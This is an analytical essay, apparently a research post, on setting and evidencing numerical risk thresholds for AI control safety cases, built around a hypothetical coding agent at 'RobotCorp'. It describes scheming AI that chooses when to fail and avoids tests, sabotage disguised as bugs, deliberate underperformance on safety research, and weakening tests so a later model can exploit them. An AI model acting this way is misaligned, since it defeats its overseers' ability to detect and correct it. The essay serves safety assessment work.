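In their December 2025 assessment of twelve companies' safety frameworks, Stelling and colleagues scored how well each company defined the risk it would tolerate. Meta scored highest, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity, and none documented a process for choosing it. Nearly all scored zero for seeking outside guidance, despite what they had promised in Seoul. The scores measure what companies had written down, so a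 company might have had a clearer limit internally.

Several companies were specific about the scale of harm. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither gave the probability at which it would stop, so a reader could not tell, for example, whether OpenAI would accept a 1 in 100 chance of causing thousands of deaths.

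The gap was widest for the risks that a control safety case addresses. xAI defined no tolerance for loss of control. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and declined to attach any risk acceptance criteria to them. A developer writing a control case under either framework would have had to invent its own threshold, as RobotCorp did.

More recent work suggests little has changed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) still describes the companies' thresholds as largely qualitative or based on capabilities. It gives the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, which is the right concern but too vague to enforce consistently. OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk fits the same description, since it tests whether protections are "sufficient".

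Legislators have not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues quote the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to manage risks in proportion to their "severity and probability". For high-risk systems, the Act requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Its threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations determines which models receive extra scrutiny, not how much risk they may pose. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply, but the Code leaves the risk threshold to the safety frameworks that companies write themselves.

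California's SB 53 also relies on those documents. Stelling and colleagues report that it requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for violating them, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to avoid numerical thresholds. A developer that promised to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 might have to explain an estimate of 1 in 5,000, but it would be much harder to prove that a developer had broken a promise to keep the risk "acceptable".

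American nuclear law began in the same way. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, and for two decades regulators approved reactors without directly addressing how safe was safe enough. F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear official, suggested a numerical criterion in 1967, but according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) history, the first method for estimating the overall risk from an American reactor dates from 1975. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 made the question urgent, and in 1986 the NRC adopted its final safety goals as a policy statement, not a binding regulation. The NRC therefore had a way to estimate the risk eleven years before it settled on a limit, whereas AI developers who put a number in their top-level claims are choosing a limit before they have a way to estimate the risk.

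## Whether evidence can support the number

The most direct way to estimate a risk is to run the system and count how often the unacceptable outcome happens. RobotCorp wants to claim a risk below 1 in 10,000 a quarter, and confirming that by counting would take thousands of years. So it has to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of its safeguards, and on assumptions that connect the tests to the claim. The tests are mostly feasible, but the assumptions are harder to support, especially that the safeguards won't all fail together.

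### 30,000 quarters without harm

Let p be the chance of unacceptable harm in any one quarter, and suppose that what happens in one quarter doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting through n quarters without harm is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use the same formula for a program that receives n inputs. RobotCorp can be 95% confident that its risk is below p if its clean record is so long that a system with a risk of p or more would match it at most 5% of the time:

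(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The top of this fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so the number of quarters required is roughly:

n ≈ 3/p

Showing with 95% confidence that the risk of harm is below 1 in 10,000 a quarter would take about 30,000 quarters, or 7,500 years, without harm. If harm occurred once, the requirement would rise to about 47,000 quarters. Ten years without harm would show only that the risk is below about 7% a quarter, at the same confidence.

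A developer with 10,000 customers could collect 30,000 quarters in nine months, but those quarters wouldn't be independent if the customers all ran the same model, because every copy would have the same flaws. If some future event would make every copy misbehave, 10,000 customers provide little more evidence than one before it happens. The system also has to stay the same, so strictly speaking RobotCorp should restart its count of clean quarters whenever a change requires it to repeat its validation.

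Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that even a repair can introduce a new fault. They see no way to be confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired software for a long time. Testing also finds the frequent faults first, so the rare ones remain. In data they cite from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

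They reach a similar limit by starting instead from what an observer believed before the test. Somebody with no prior opinion who sees software run for t₀ hours without failing should give it a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. By the same formula, RobotCorp would need 9,999 quarters without harm, or about 2,500 years, before the chance of harm in the next quarter fell to 1 in 10,000.

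An observer with a strong prior belief in the system needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants software that will probably run for a million hours but is willing to test it for only a thousand. The observer essentially has to believe the software will run for a million hours before the test begins.

A developer's track record can't easily justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last ten models were all safe could therefore claim a 92% chance that the eleventh will be. Even this assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

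Butler and Finelli call a system "ultrareliable" if it fails less than once in 10 million hours. If RobotCorp's agent ran day and night, its bound would allow about 5 failures in 100 million hours, so it would have to meet that standard. For a flight computer with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, Butler and Finelli calculate that testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

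Systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly are an exception. If a system handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall to 16 days. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. This is encouraging for AI developers, who can run thousands of tests in parallel. If RobotCorp could reproduce a quarter's worth of dangerous situations in a minute, it could test 30,000 quarters' worth in three weeks, but it would have to know which situations to reproduce.

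### Forecasting from small tests

A tester with access to a language model's internal calculations can often work out the probability of a particular answer, even if the model never gives it. This is more informative than checking whether any sampled answers are harmful. If a tester draws n answers and none is harmful, the result is almost useless for judging probabilities far below 1 in n. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a test can't distinguish a probability of 1 in 10 billion from one 10 billion times smaller.

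Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. For each test prompt, they find the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour. They convert these probabilities into scores, fit a straight line to the ten highest, and extend the line to predict how risky the worst prompt will be when there are many more prompts. They expect a straight line because of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large observations.

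The main experiments used prompts that asked Claude models for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the risk of the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The main forecasting method improves on counting failures because it could warn of behaviour that had not yet appeared.

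The forecasts are still too inaccurate to establish a number like RobotCorp's. When Jones and colleagues used 1,000 prompts to forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in a deployment of up to 500,000, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. With an error of that size, an estimate of 1 in 10,000 could mean a true risk as high as 1 in 500 or as low as 1 in 200,000.

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to scheming. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions they had tested made the misaligned answer more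 likely than not. They acknowledge that a model's multiple-choice answers may not reflect what it would do when it can act freely.

All these forecasts assume that the prompts in deployment come from the same source as the prompts in the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users change how they use the model, or when an adversary adapts to it. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests, because they had to generate enough prompts to check the forecasts.

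A change in how a model is used can reveal new kinds of failure that existing tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this happened when staff began limited internal use of a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. When it replayed a small set of the earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

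OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that testing must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause. The episode supports this, and also shows why a low failure rate in tests can't simply be used as the number in a top-level claim, since the tests covered shorter tasks than the model was built for. OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. By the 3/p rule, that is good evidence that such failures are no longer common, but very weak evidence that they are rarer than 1 in 10,000.

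Researchers are still working out how to measure rare behaviour even when conditions stay the same. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of individual rare events, which could supply inputs to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for finding realistic examples of a rare behaviour, so that developers can see the different forms it takes. Even on simple behaviours, such as using certain words, no method was both efficient and faithful to what the model would actually produce. No training method from earlier research beat the baseline of training a copy of the model on genuine examples.

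### When the AI chooses its moment

A scheming AI creates a more serious problem than a change in use. In Butler and Finelli's model, the outside world supplies the inputs, and the software has the same small chance of failing on each. A scheming AI could instead decide when to fail. An agent that causes harm in one quarter out of 50, but never when it suspects a test, could pass 30,000 tests in a row. Those results would seem to show that its risk was below 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 50, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't correct the error.

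A control argument is meant to avoid this problem by assuming that the AI will make an attempt and having a red team make attempts in its place. Each trial is then an attempt rather than a quarter. RobotCorp can't observe 30,000 quarters, but it can plant as many faults in its code as its budget allows and count how many its checks catch. If the checks have to stop all but 1 in 200 attempts, the 3/p rule requires about 600 attempts with no misses.

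For RobotCorp's checks, Barrett and colleagues specify an adversary that knows the whole review process and writes code at least as well as the company's best reviewer. This is suitably pessimistic, but the people planting the faults have to be as capable as that adversary. If the agent writes better code than anyone at RobotCorp, the company might catch all 600 planted faults and still not know which of the agent's faults it would miss.

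The attempts also need to differ from one another. A red team that tries the same idea 600 times has run something closer to one trial than to 600. Even varied attempts can mislead, because the 3/p rule is about the average attempt, and a capable adversary would choose the best one. Suppose the red team tries 100 strategies equally often, and the checks always catch 99 of them but miss the last one half the time. On average the checks miss 1 attempt in 200, which is exactly the target, but an AI that worked out which strategy was best would succeed half the time.

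RobotCorp should therefore report the failure rate for the most successful strategy as well as the average. This takes many more trials, since 600 attempts spread over 100 strategies leave only six for each. Six attempts without a failure support an upper bound of about 40% on a strategy's failure rate. A red team can manage with fewer trials if it correctly identifies the hopeless strategies, drops them early, and concentrates on the promising ones.

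Finally, RobotCorp has to convert the risk per attempt into a risk per quarter. If each attempt has a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing harm and the agent makes 20 attempts in a quarter, the risk for the quarter is about 1 in 2,000. RobotCorp plans to suspend the agent as soon as it confirms that the agent is scheming, which should limit the number of attempts. But an agent whose failed attempts looked like ordinary bugs could keep trying. The claim therefore depends on how well RobotCorp can tell sabotage from honest mistakes, as well as on how many faults it catches.

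### What layers add

RobotCorp's argument about product code has to meet the scheming allocation of 1 in 40,000. It has three layers: the agent lacks the ability to scheme, code oversight will catch harmful code, and physical limits on the robots will prevent harm from any code that gets through. If the layers fail independently, their failure rates multiply, so each can be fairly unreliable. Three layers that each fail 2.9% of the time would all fail about once in 41,000 attempts.

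The table shows how much testing this could save. It uses the 3/p rule, with 95% confidence in each layer separately.

| Independent layers | Highest failure rate for each | Clean trials for each | Clean trials in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 40,000 | 120,000 | 120,000 |
| Two | 0.5% | 600 | 1,200 |
| Three | 2.9% | About 100 | About 300 |

These totals are slightly too low, because 95% confidence in each of two layers doesn't give 95% confidence in both. To have at least 95% confidence in both, RobotCorp could require 97.5% in each, which raises the 600 trials to about 740. A red team could still run that many in a few weeks, compared with the 7,500 years of waiting.

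The row for three layers is probably irrelevant to RobotCorp, because Barrett and colleagues expect to drop the inability layer from any future version of the case. They took that layer from Google DeepMind's safety case, which they call flawed, and they admit that keeping it makes their own case somewhat incoherent. Without the inability layer, code oversight and the physical limits must each fail no more than 0.5% of the time.

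The inability layer doesn't fit this arithmetic very well, because the agent either has the ability to scheme or lacks it, while code checks can catch one attempt and miss the next. The 2.9% would have to be the chance that RobotCorp is wrong about the agent's ability. If RobotCorp is wrong, the layer fails on every attempt, and the agent may well also be better than expected at getting past the other layers.

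The small numbers depend on assuming that failures are independent, and that assumption has often failed in software. Engineers have long tried to make programs more reliable by having separate teams write versions from the same specification, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, but they failed together much more often than independent programs would have. The researchers could reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

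One reason is that some problems are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Strigini explain that when one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. The same could happen to RobotCorp's layers. Suppose neither layer ever misses an ordinary sabotage attempt, but one attempt in ten is difficult and each layer misses 5% of those. Each layer then fails on 0.5% of all attempts, as required. But both fail on 0.25% of the difficult attempts, which is 1 in 4,000 attempts overall, ten times the scheming allocation. If the agent makes only difficult attempts, the risk is 1 in 400.

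A shared cause of failure can raise the risk even more. If something defeats all the layers at once 1% of the time, the total risk is about 1%, which is 400 times RobotCorp's allocation, however reliable each layer is otherwise. For example, the engineers who design the physical limits and the reviewers who check the code might work from the same list of ways a robot can hurt somebody. If the list leaves one out, neither group will be looking for it.

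RobotCorp could look for shared causes by testing both layers together, on robots with nobody nearby. Around 300 clean trials would give it 95% confidence that the layers fail together less than 1% of the time, which would be useful to know. To show that they fail together less than once in 40,000 attempts, it would need 120,000 trials, the same number as for a single layer. Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion about software in general. The chance that two components fail together can be no larger than the risk the developer wants to claim, so showing this directly takes as much testing as a system without layers would need.

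They also show that a long record without joint failures can mislead. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and both fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers who ran them for a century would probably never see a joint failure. They might conclude that the programs fail independently and calculate a joint failure rate of 1 in 10 billion hours, which is 1,000 times too low.

Layers are still valuable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using different versions of a program makes a system somewhat more reliable than using one. RobotCorp's layers should help more, because a physical limit on a robot arm and a code review have much less in common than 27 programs written from one specification. Barrett and colleagues also try to prevent shared failures within code oversight. They want its tools to miss different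 things, and they don't count any tool that the agent helped to build towards the number of different tools. But they still list shared failure as an open doubt about their case and rate it as highly serious.

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities also hides the fact that the physical limits don't protect against every unacceptable harm. RobotCorp counts a loss of more than $10 million as unacceptable. A limit on how hard a robot can push might save a worker's hand, but it wouldn't stop bad code from halting a customer's factory for a month. Code oversight may be the only layer that guards against such losses, and it would then have to meet the allocation of 1 in 40,000 alone.

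Most of the evidence for either layer doesn't exist yet. Barrett and colleagues mark the items that would support code oversight "to be gathered", including the tests with planted faults, a measure of whether the tools miss the same things, and a trial of how quickly RobotCorp can suspend the agent. They haven't set the share of planted faults that the checks must catch. They make three claims about the physical limits and list no evidence for them. These gaps are reasonable for a company that is only deciding whether to fund more work, but they mean 1 in 40,000 is currently a target.

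### Doubt about the argument

Even if test results are good, the argument connecting them to the claim may be wrong. Barrett et al. (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence a whole argument deserves. They used a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks, which claims that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The fragment has three claims supported by evidence, such as that monitoring will detect the attack within a day, and four assumptions that connect the evidence and the claims.

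If the parts are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the confidence in the conclusion is the product of the confidence in each. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the developer needs a confidence q in each part such that:

q⁷ = 0.95

This gives q = 99.3%. Adding up the doubts is more cautious and doesn't require independence, but it gives nearly the same answer, because 5% of doubt shared among seven parts is about 0.7% each. Confidence in the conclusion falls sharply when confidence in the parts is lower. When Barrett and colleagues tried confidences of 60%, 90% and 80% in the three claims, along with some doubt about the assumptions, multiplying gave 20% confidence in the conclusion and adding up the doubts gave zero.

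A complete safety case has many more parts, and with 50 of them the developer would need 99.9% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% for claims about how people and organisations will behave in future. They also tried producing such estimates by having language models play a panel of experts who revise their views over several rounds. For seven of the eight known doubts about the cyber case, the panel estimated a 62% to 73% chance that the doubt would prove correct. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, which shows that the method is consistent but not that it is accurate.

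These calculations may give too low a figure. A developer who splits one vague step into five careful ones gets a lower result, because each step adds room for doubt. The calculations also treat every part of a case as essential, when a good case might support the same claim in two different ways. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the results by hand for such reasons, and recommend caution with the absolute figures. But this also lets an assessor raise the result to whatever the developer needs.

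A simpler calculation avoids the structure of the argument and asks what a stated level of confidence is worth. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the observation that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about safety. Suppose an expert has a doubt x that the risk is below a bound y. With probability 1 − x the bound holds, and the risk is at most y. With probability x it doesn't hold, and the risk could be anything up to 1. In the worst case, the overall risk is:

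(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

For RobotCorp, 95% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000 means that x is 0.05 and y is 0.0001. The formula gives 0.0501, so the claim guarantees only that the risk is no more than about 5%, which is 500 times the number in the claim. To guarantee 1 in 10,000, RobotCorp would also need its doubt about the bound to be below 1 in 10,000, for example by having 99.995% confidence in a bound of 1 in 20,000.

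The worst case assumes that harm is certain if the argument is wrong, which seems far too pessimistic for a coding agent. The decision-maker in an earlier example put the risk of harm if the argument is wrong at 1 in 100, which gave an overall risk of about 6 in 10,000. Nearly all the difference between 5% and 6 in 10,000 comes from that judgement, so RobotCorp should try to support it with evidence. By the 3/p rule, about 300 clean quarters at comparable companies would be enough. That would be realistic for ordinary faults, but a scheming AI waiting for a better opportunity would produce the same clean record.

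Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a closely related argument about catastrophic risks in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). One of their examples was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the chance was minute. Ord and his co-authors replied that the calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound, and that the full probability is:

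P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

If the physicists' figure is 1 in a billion and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument contains a serious flaw, the chance of a flaw may matter much more than the figure itself. When there are other reasons to think the danger is small, a critic can reasonably answer that a flawed argument doesn't make disaster likely, just as a student's arithmetic mistake in a proof that a bridge is safe doesn't weaken the bridge. This answer works less well for a control argument, because the developer has assumed from the start that the AI is trying to cause harm, so a flaw in the argument might leave little to stop it.

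Older industries have accepted weaker numerical claims than they would like, or none at all. Littlewood and Strigini quote guidance for airliner software that set no numerical limit on errors, because no available method could establish one with enough confidence, and relied on good engineering practice instead. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The British nuclear industry's guidelines at the time did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers who needed a lower failure rate had to add a separate safety mechanism.

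A cap of this kind would suit AI control cases, but it should cover shared failures as well as individual safeguards. If a regulator required everyone to assume at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that all the safeguards would fail together, RobotCorp could not claim a risk below 1 in 1,000 for scheming through product code. It would then have to accept a higher risk threshold or keep the agent away from code that could hurt people.

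## What the claim leaves out

Even if RobotCorp gathered all the missing evidence and showed that its risk was below 1 in 10,000 a quarter, its customers could still face risks from the coding agent. The claim covers only one company, a few kinds of harm and three months of the agent's work, and it depends partly on safety cases that other people have yet to write.

A developer can only support a narrow claim, so leaving things out isn't wrong in itself. But readers may mistake 1 in 10,000 for the whole risk.

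### Harms that don't count

A claim that weight theft has a low probability doesn't cover an AI that stays on the company's servers and does its job slightly badly. If the AI helps with safety research, it might run experiments a little carelessly for a year, and the company might then trust safeguards that don't work. In that case, there might be no single event whose probability the developer could bound.

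Anthropic deals with this by counting events that come before the harm. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, explains that the report covers eight pathways in which sabotage "creates the conditions for a later catastrophic outcome". The contents list of Anthropic's February risk report includes diffuse underperformance on safety research as a separate pathway. This fills the gap, but underperformance is hard to recognise. A company will probably notice if its weights turn up on the internet, but it may never learn that its safety research was 5% worse than it should have been, so it couldn't tell whether a bound on that outcome had held.

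A claim based on a cut-off can also miss harm that builds up gradually. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticises Anthropic's argument for overlooking the possibility of AI substantially speeding up AI research before fully automating it. A claim about full automation could remain true while a partial speed-up was already outpacing the company's safeguards.

RobotCorp's cut-off for unacceptable harm is a loss of $10 million. Suppose the agent's code causes five accidents at five factories, each costing $9 million. Barrett and colleagues measure harm "over the lifetime of deployed products", which could mean that RobotCorp should add the losses together. The $45 million total would then be unacceptable harm, but if RobotCorp judged each accident separately, none would reach the cut-off.

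Adding the losses together seems fairer, but it makes the claim much harder to support. RobotCorp also counts more than one casualty as unacceptable, so two minor injuries at different factories, years apart, would together count as unacceptable. A company with thousands of robots in service would struggle to show that the chance of this was below 1 in 10,000.

The cut-off also can't distinguish a $10 million loss from a catastrophe, which is why RobotCorp would need separate bounds for larger harms.

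Even a harm that meets the definition can be missing from the argument. Barrett and colleagues compared their case with British guidance on insider threats and noticed that their case put little emphasis on leaks of commercial secrets. A leaked robot design could easily cost RobotCorp more than $10 million. But the part of the case about the company's own systems covers only finance systems and commercial contracts, so the case contains no argument that such a leak is unlikely.

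### Causes left to other safety cases

RobotCorp leaves harm from human malice and honest mistakes to separate safety cases. This division of labour is sensible because people who know how to stop a dishonest employee may know little about scheming AI, but someone still has to combine the results.

Barrett and colleagues name the head of product development as the decision-maker, but they don't assign anyone to check that the cases fit together. If the team writing the misuse case considered a full year and counted only losses above $1 billion, RobotCorp couldn't add its result to a three-month bound on losses above $10 million, even if the team's work was excellent.

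Harms with several causes are harder to assign to a single safety case. The comparison with insider threats showed that RobotCorp's case doesn't consider an agent that influences employees, makes a malicious employee more skilled, or helps an outsider reach the company's data. Barrett and colleagues think leaving misuse to another case may be reasonable in a research exercise, but that in a real project the same omission might mean the team had chosen the wrong risk pathways to study.

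The dominant-cause rule doesn't settle which case should cover harm that scheming and human malice cause together. If a scheming agent feeds misleading advice to an engineer who already wants to damage the company, the harm may need both of them, and neither is clearly dominant. RobotCorp could safely include the scenario in both cases, but that would leave a smaller risk budget for everything else. If the scenario had a 1 in 200,000 chance, it would use up a fifth of the scheming allocation and a tenth of the malice allocation.

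Some causes don't fit neatly into any of the cases. For example, a specification might allow a robot arm to move too fast, and the agent might write exactly what it asks for. RobotCorp's checks can confirm that code matches an approved requirement but not that the requirement is right, so Barrett and colleagues leave this danger to the people who write requirements and to the physical limits on the robots. They also worry that employees will change their behaviour in unforeseeable ways as they get used to the agent. They rate this doubt as highly serious and don't think better evidence or arguments could resolve it.

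Frontier developers have similar gaps. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that Google DeepMind's framework has categories for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment, but none for combinations such as a person misusing a misaligned model. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August report sets out three threat models and isn't meant to be exhaustive, so the sum of their risks would be only part of the total.

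Nobody adds up the risks across companies, although a society-wide limit would require it. The closest attempt is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It shows that outsiders can examine several companies at once, but it covered only the risk of rogue deployments, and its assessment window was one month.

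### Harm after the window closes

RobotCorp's claim covers three months of the agent's work, but the code may run in customers' robots for years. If the company renews its claim every quarter for five years, its newest robots could contain code from 20 quarters. The latest claim would cover only the most recent quarter.

Barrett and colleagues record three doubts about timing and answer each of them. One is that RobotCorp might detect scheming too late to prevent harm. They answer that the agent's code can't reach anything important until it has passed review. If RobotCorp discovers a problem later, it suspends the agent and quarantines its code by tracing everything the agent has contributed since the last version known to be clean, removing it from every build and checking it again. However, the bad code remains in the build until the quarantine starts, and they still record that delay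 as a defeater.

The agent might also become more capable during the three months. To address this, RobotCorp relies on its rule that any configuration change triggers revalidation. Barrett and colleagues point out that the existing safety standards ISO 26262 and UL 4600 impose the same kind of obligation when somebody modifies a system.

Revalidating when the configuration changes works for changes that RobotCorp makes deliberately. But the agent could also become more effective by accumulating context and learning about the code and its reviewers, which wouldn't change the configuration or trigger revalidation. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they lack confidence on this point. Clymer and colleagues add that users may discover new ways to make an AI misbehave, and that some systems may keep learning after release. RobotCorp could repeat its tests every few weeks even if nothing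 had changed, but this would cost more and still leave gaps between tests.

Suspending the agent doesn't change the code in robots that customers have already bought. If RobotCorp confirms that the agent has been scheming, it will audit every shipped version containing the agent's work and, if necessary, recall the products. Barrett and colleagues aren't sure that audits and recalls would work at scale.

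A bigger problem is that the audit begins only after somebody has detected scheming, so sabotage that nobody notices would never trigger a recall. The physical limits on the robots might still prevent an injury. Barrett and colleagues assign the remaining danger to an analysis of residual risk, which they haven't done yet.

Delayed harm also makes a clean record less reassuring. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence against dangers that would show up quickly, but much weaker evidence against sabotage of safety research, which might do no visible damage until the company relied on the results.

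A model could also weaken a company's safety systems in ways that a later model exploits. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* calls these routes "precursor pathways". The earlier model might do this deliberately, or staff might come to rely on it too much. According to METR (2025), the nine pathways in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report included similar dangers, such as corrupting the training data of future models and leaving hidden weaknesses in code that could help misaligned future models.

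Suppose RobotCorp's agent weakens a test in March and a new agent causes an accident in September because the test no longer works. The claim for the first quarter should count the accident, because the first agent helped cause it. But nobody could have known that in March, and by September the company would probably be investigating the new agent.

Barrett and colleagues try to prevent this by not counting anything the agent wrote as safety evidence unless someone has independently established the same point. They also bar the agent from accessing the safety case, but this restriction is currently only a policy, and they acknowledge that somebody could break it without anyone noticing.

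### A thousand companies with the same agent

RobotCorp's claim covers only RobotCorp. Suppose 1,000 companies deploy the same coding agent and each has exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm in a given quarter. If the deployments are independent, the chance that at least one company suffers unacceptable harm is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Even if all 1,000 claims were correct, the chance of an unacceptable outcome somewhere would be nearly 1 in 10. Each board would have approved a tiny risk without considering the total.

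The deployments probably wouldn't be independent, though, because copies of a model share its weaknesses. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model has a hidden flaw. If it does, each company has a 1 in 100 chance of harm that quarter, and otherwise there is no danger. Each company's overall risk is still 1 in 10,000. In the most extreme case, either all the copies would cause harm or none would.

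| How the deployments are related | Chance that at least one company is harmed | Average number harmed if any are |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.5% | About 1 |
| Shared flaw, as described above | About 1% | About 10 |
| All fail together | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The average number of companies harmed each quarter is 0.1 in every row, but correlation makes harm less frequent and more widespread. If all 1,000 companies lost $10 million at once, the total loss would be $10 billion, and none of the individual claims covers a disaster of that size.

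Correlation also changes what companies should do after an accident. If the deployments were independent, an accident at one company would be no reason for the others to worry. In the shared-flaw example, an accident would prove that the flaw existed, and every other company's risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. They should all suspend their agents, but they can do so in response only if they hear about the accident.

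Clymer and colleagues consider a related problem, a single developer running many copies of an AI. They reject the simple formula above for this purpose, partly because a developer that catches one copy attempting something dangerous can respond by shutting down the rest. If attempts are independent and the developer shuts everything down after catching one, the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is:

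P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

Suppose each attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding and a 49.5% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. The formula assumes that copies try one at a time, and it gives 1% however many copies there are. If 1,000 copies made independent attempts at the same moment, the developer would have no time to respond, and the chance of at least one success would be over 99%.

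Clymer and colleagues warn that attempts may be simultaneous and may not be independent. An AI that fails unnoticed might learn something useful for its next attempt, so they suggest giving the AI some practice attempts before measuring its success rate.

RobotCorp can fairly reply that it isn't responsible for 999 other companies. It can't see their safeguards or control how many of them buy the agent. Barrett and colleagues say they only partly understand the wider effects of robot makers and similar companies all adopting coding agents, but they judge that RobotCorp's decision doesn't depend on those effects.

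The model's supplier is better placed to take responsibility. Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component, including the conditions under which the case holds and the model's known failures. Suppliers in other safety-critical industries already provide such documents. An AI supplier could also count its customers, warn all of them after an accident at one, and estimate the chance that many would be harmed together.

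### Harm without a broken part

RobotCorp's argument depends on layers of protection, and its bound on scheming comes from estimating how often each layer fails. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that people can lose control of an AI even when no part of the system has failed. They define loss of control as no longer being able to reliably limit, audit, reverse or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

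One study examined an imaginary frontier developer, based on public documents, that lets a coding agent work on the developer's software. The study assumed that the developer already had safeguards such as monitoring, human review and restricted access. It applied three established methods of safety analysis, which examine how people and systems interact.

In one scenario, the detector, the safety team and the off switch all work as designed, but the process connecting them is too slow. The team correctly decides to shut down an agent but gives the order too late, perhaps because the alert waited in a queue or the company's approval procedure took too long.

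Control can also erode gradually. Suppose a reviewer at RobotCorp checks 16 changes a day and spends half an hour on each. As the agent becomes popular, the number rises to 48, leaving ten minutes for each, though the reviewer still follows every rule. Carlucci and colleagues describe how permission exceptions could accumulate and monitoring rules could disappear in the same period, because everyone is under the same pressure to work faster.

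This kind of drift would be especially bad for a claim that depends on multiplying failure rates. Suppose busier reviewers and customer requests for faster robots raise the miss rates of RobotCorp's code checks and physical limits from 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 each. Each layer would still stop 98% of attempts, but even if the two still fail independently, the combined miss rate would be 1 in 2,500, or 16 times the scheming allocation.

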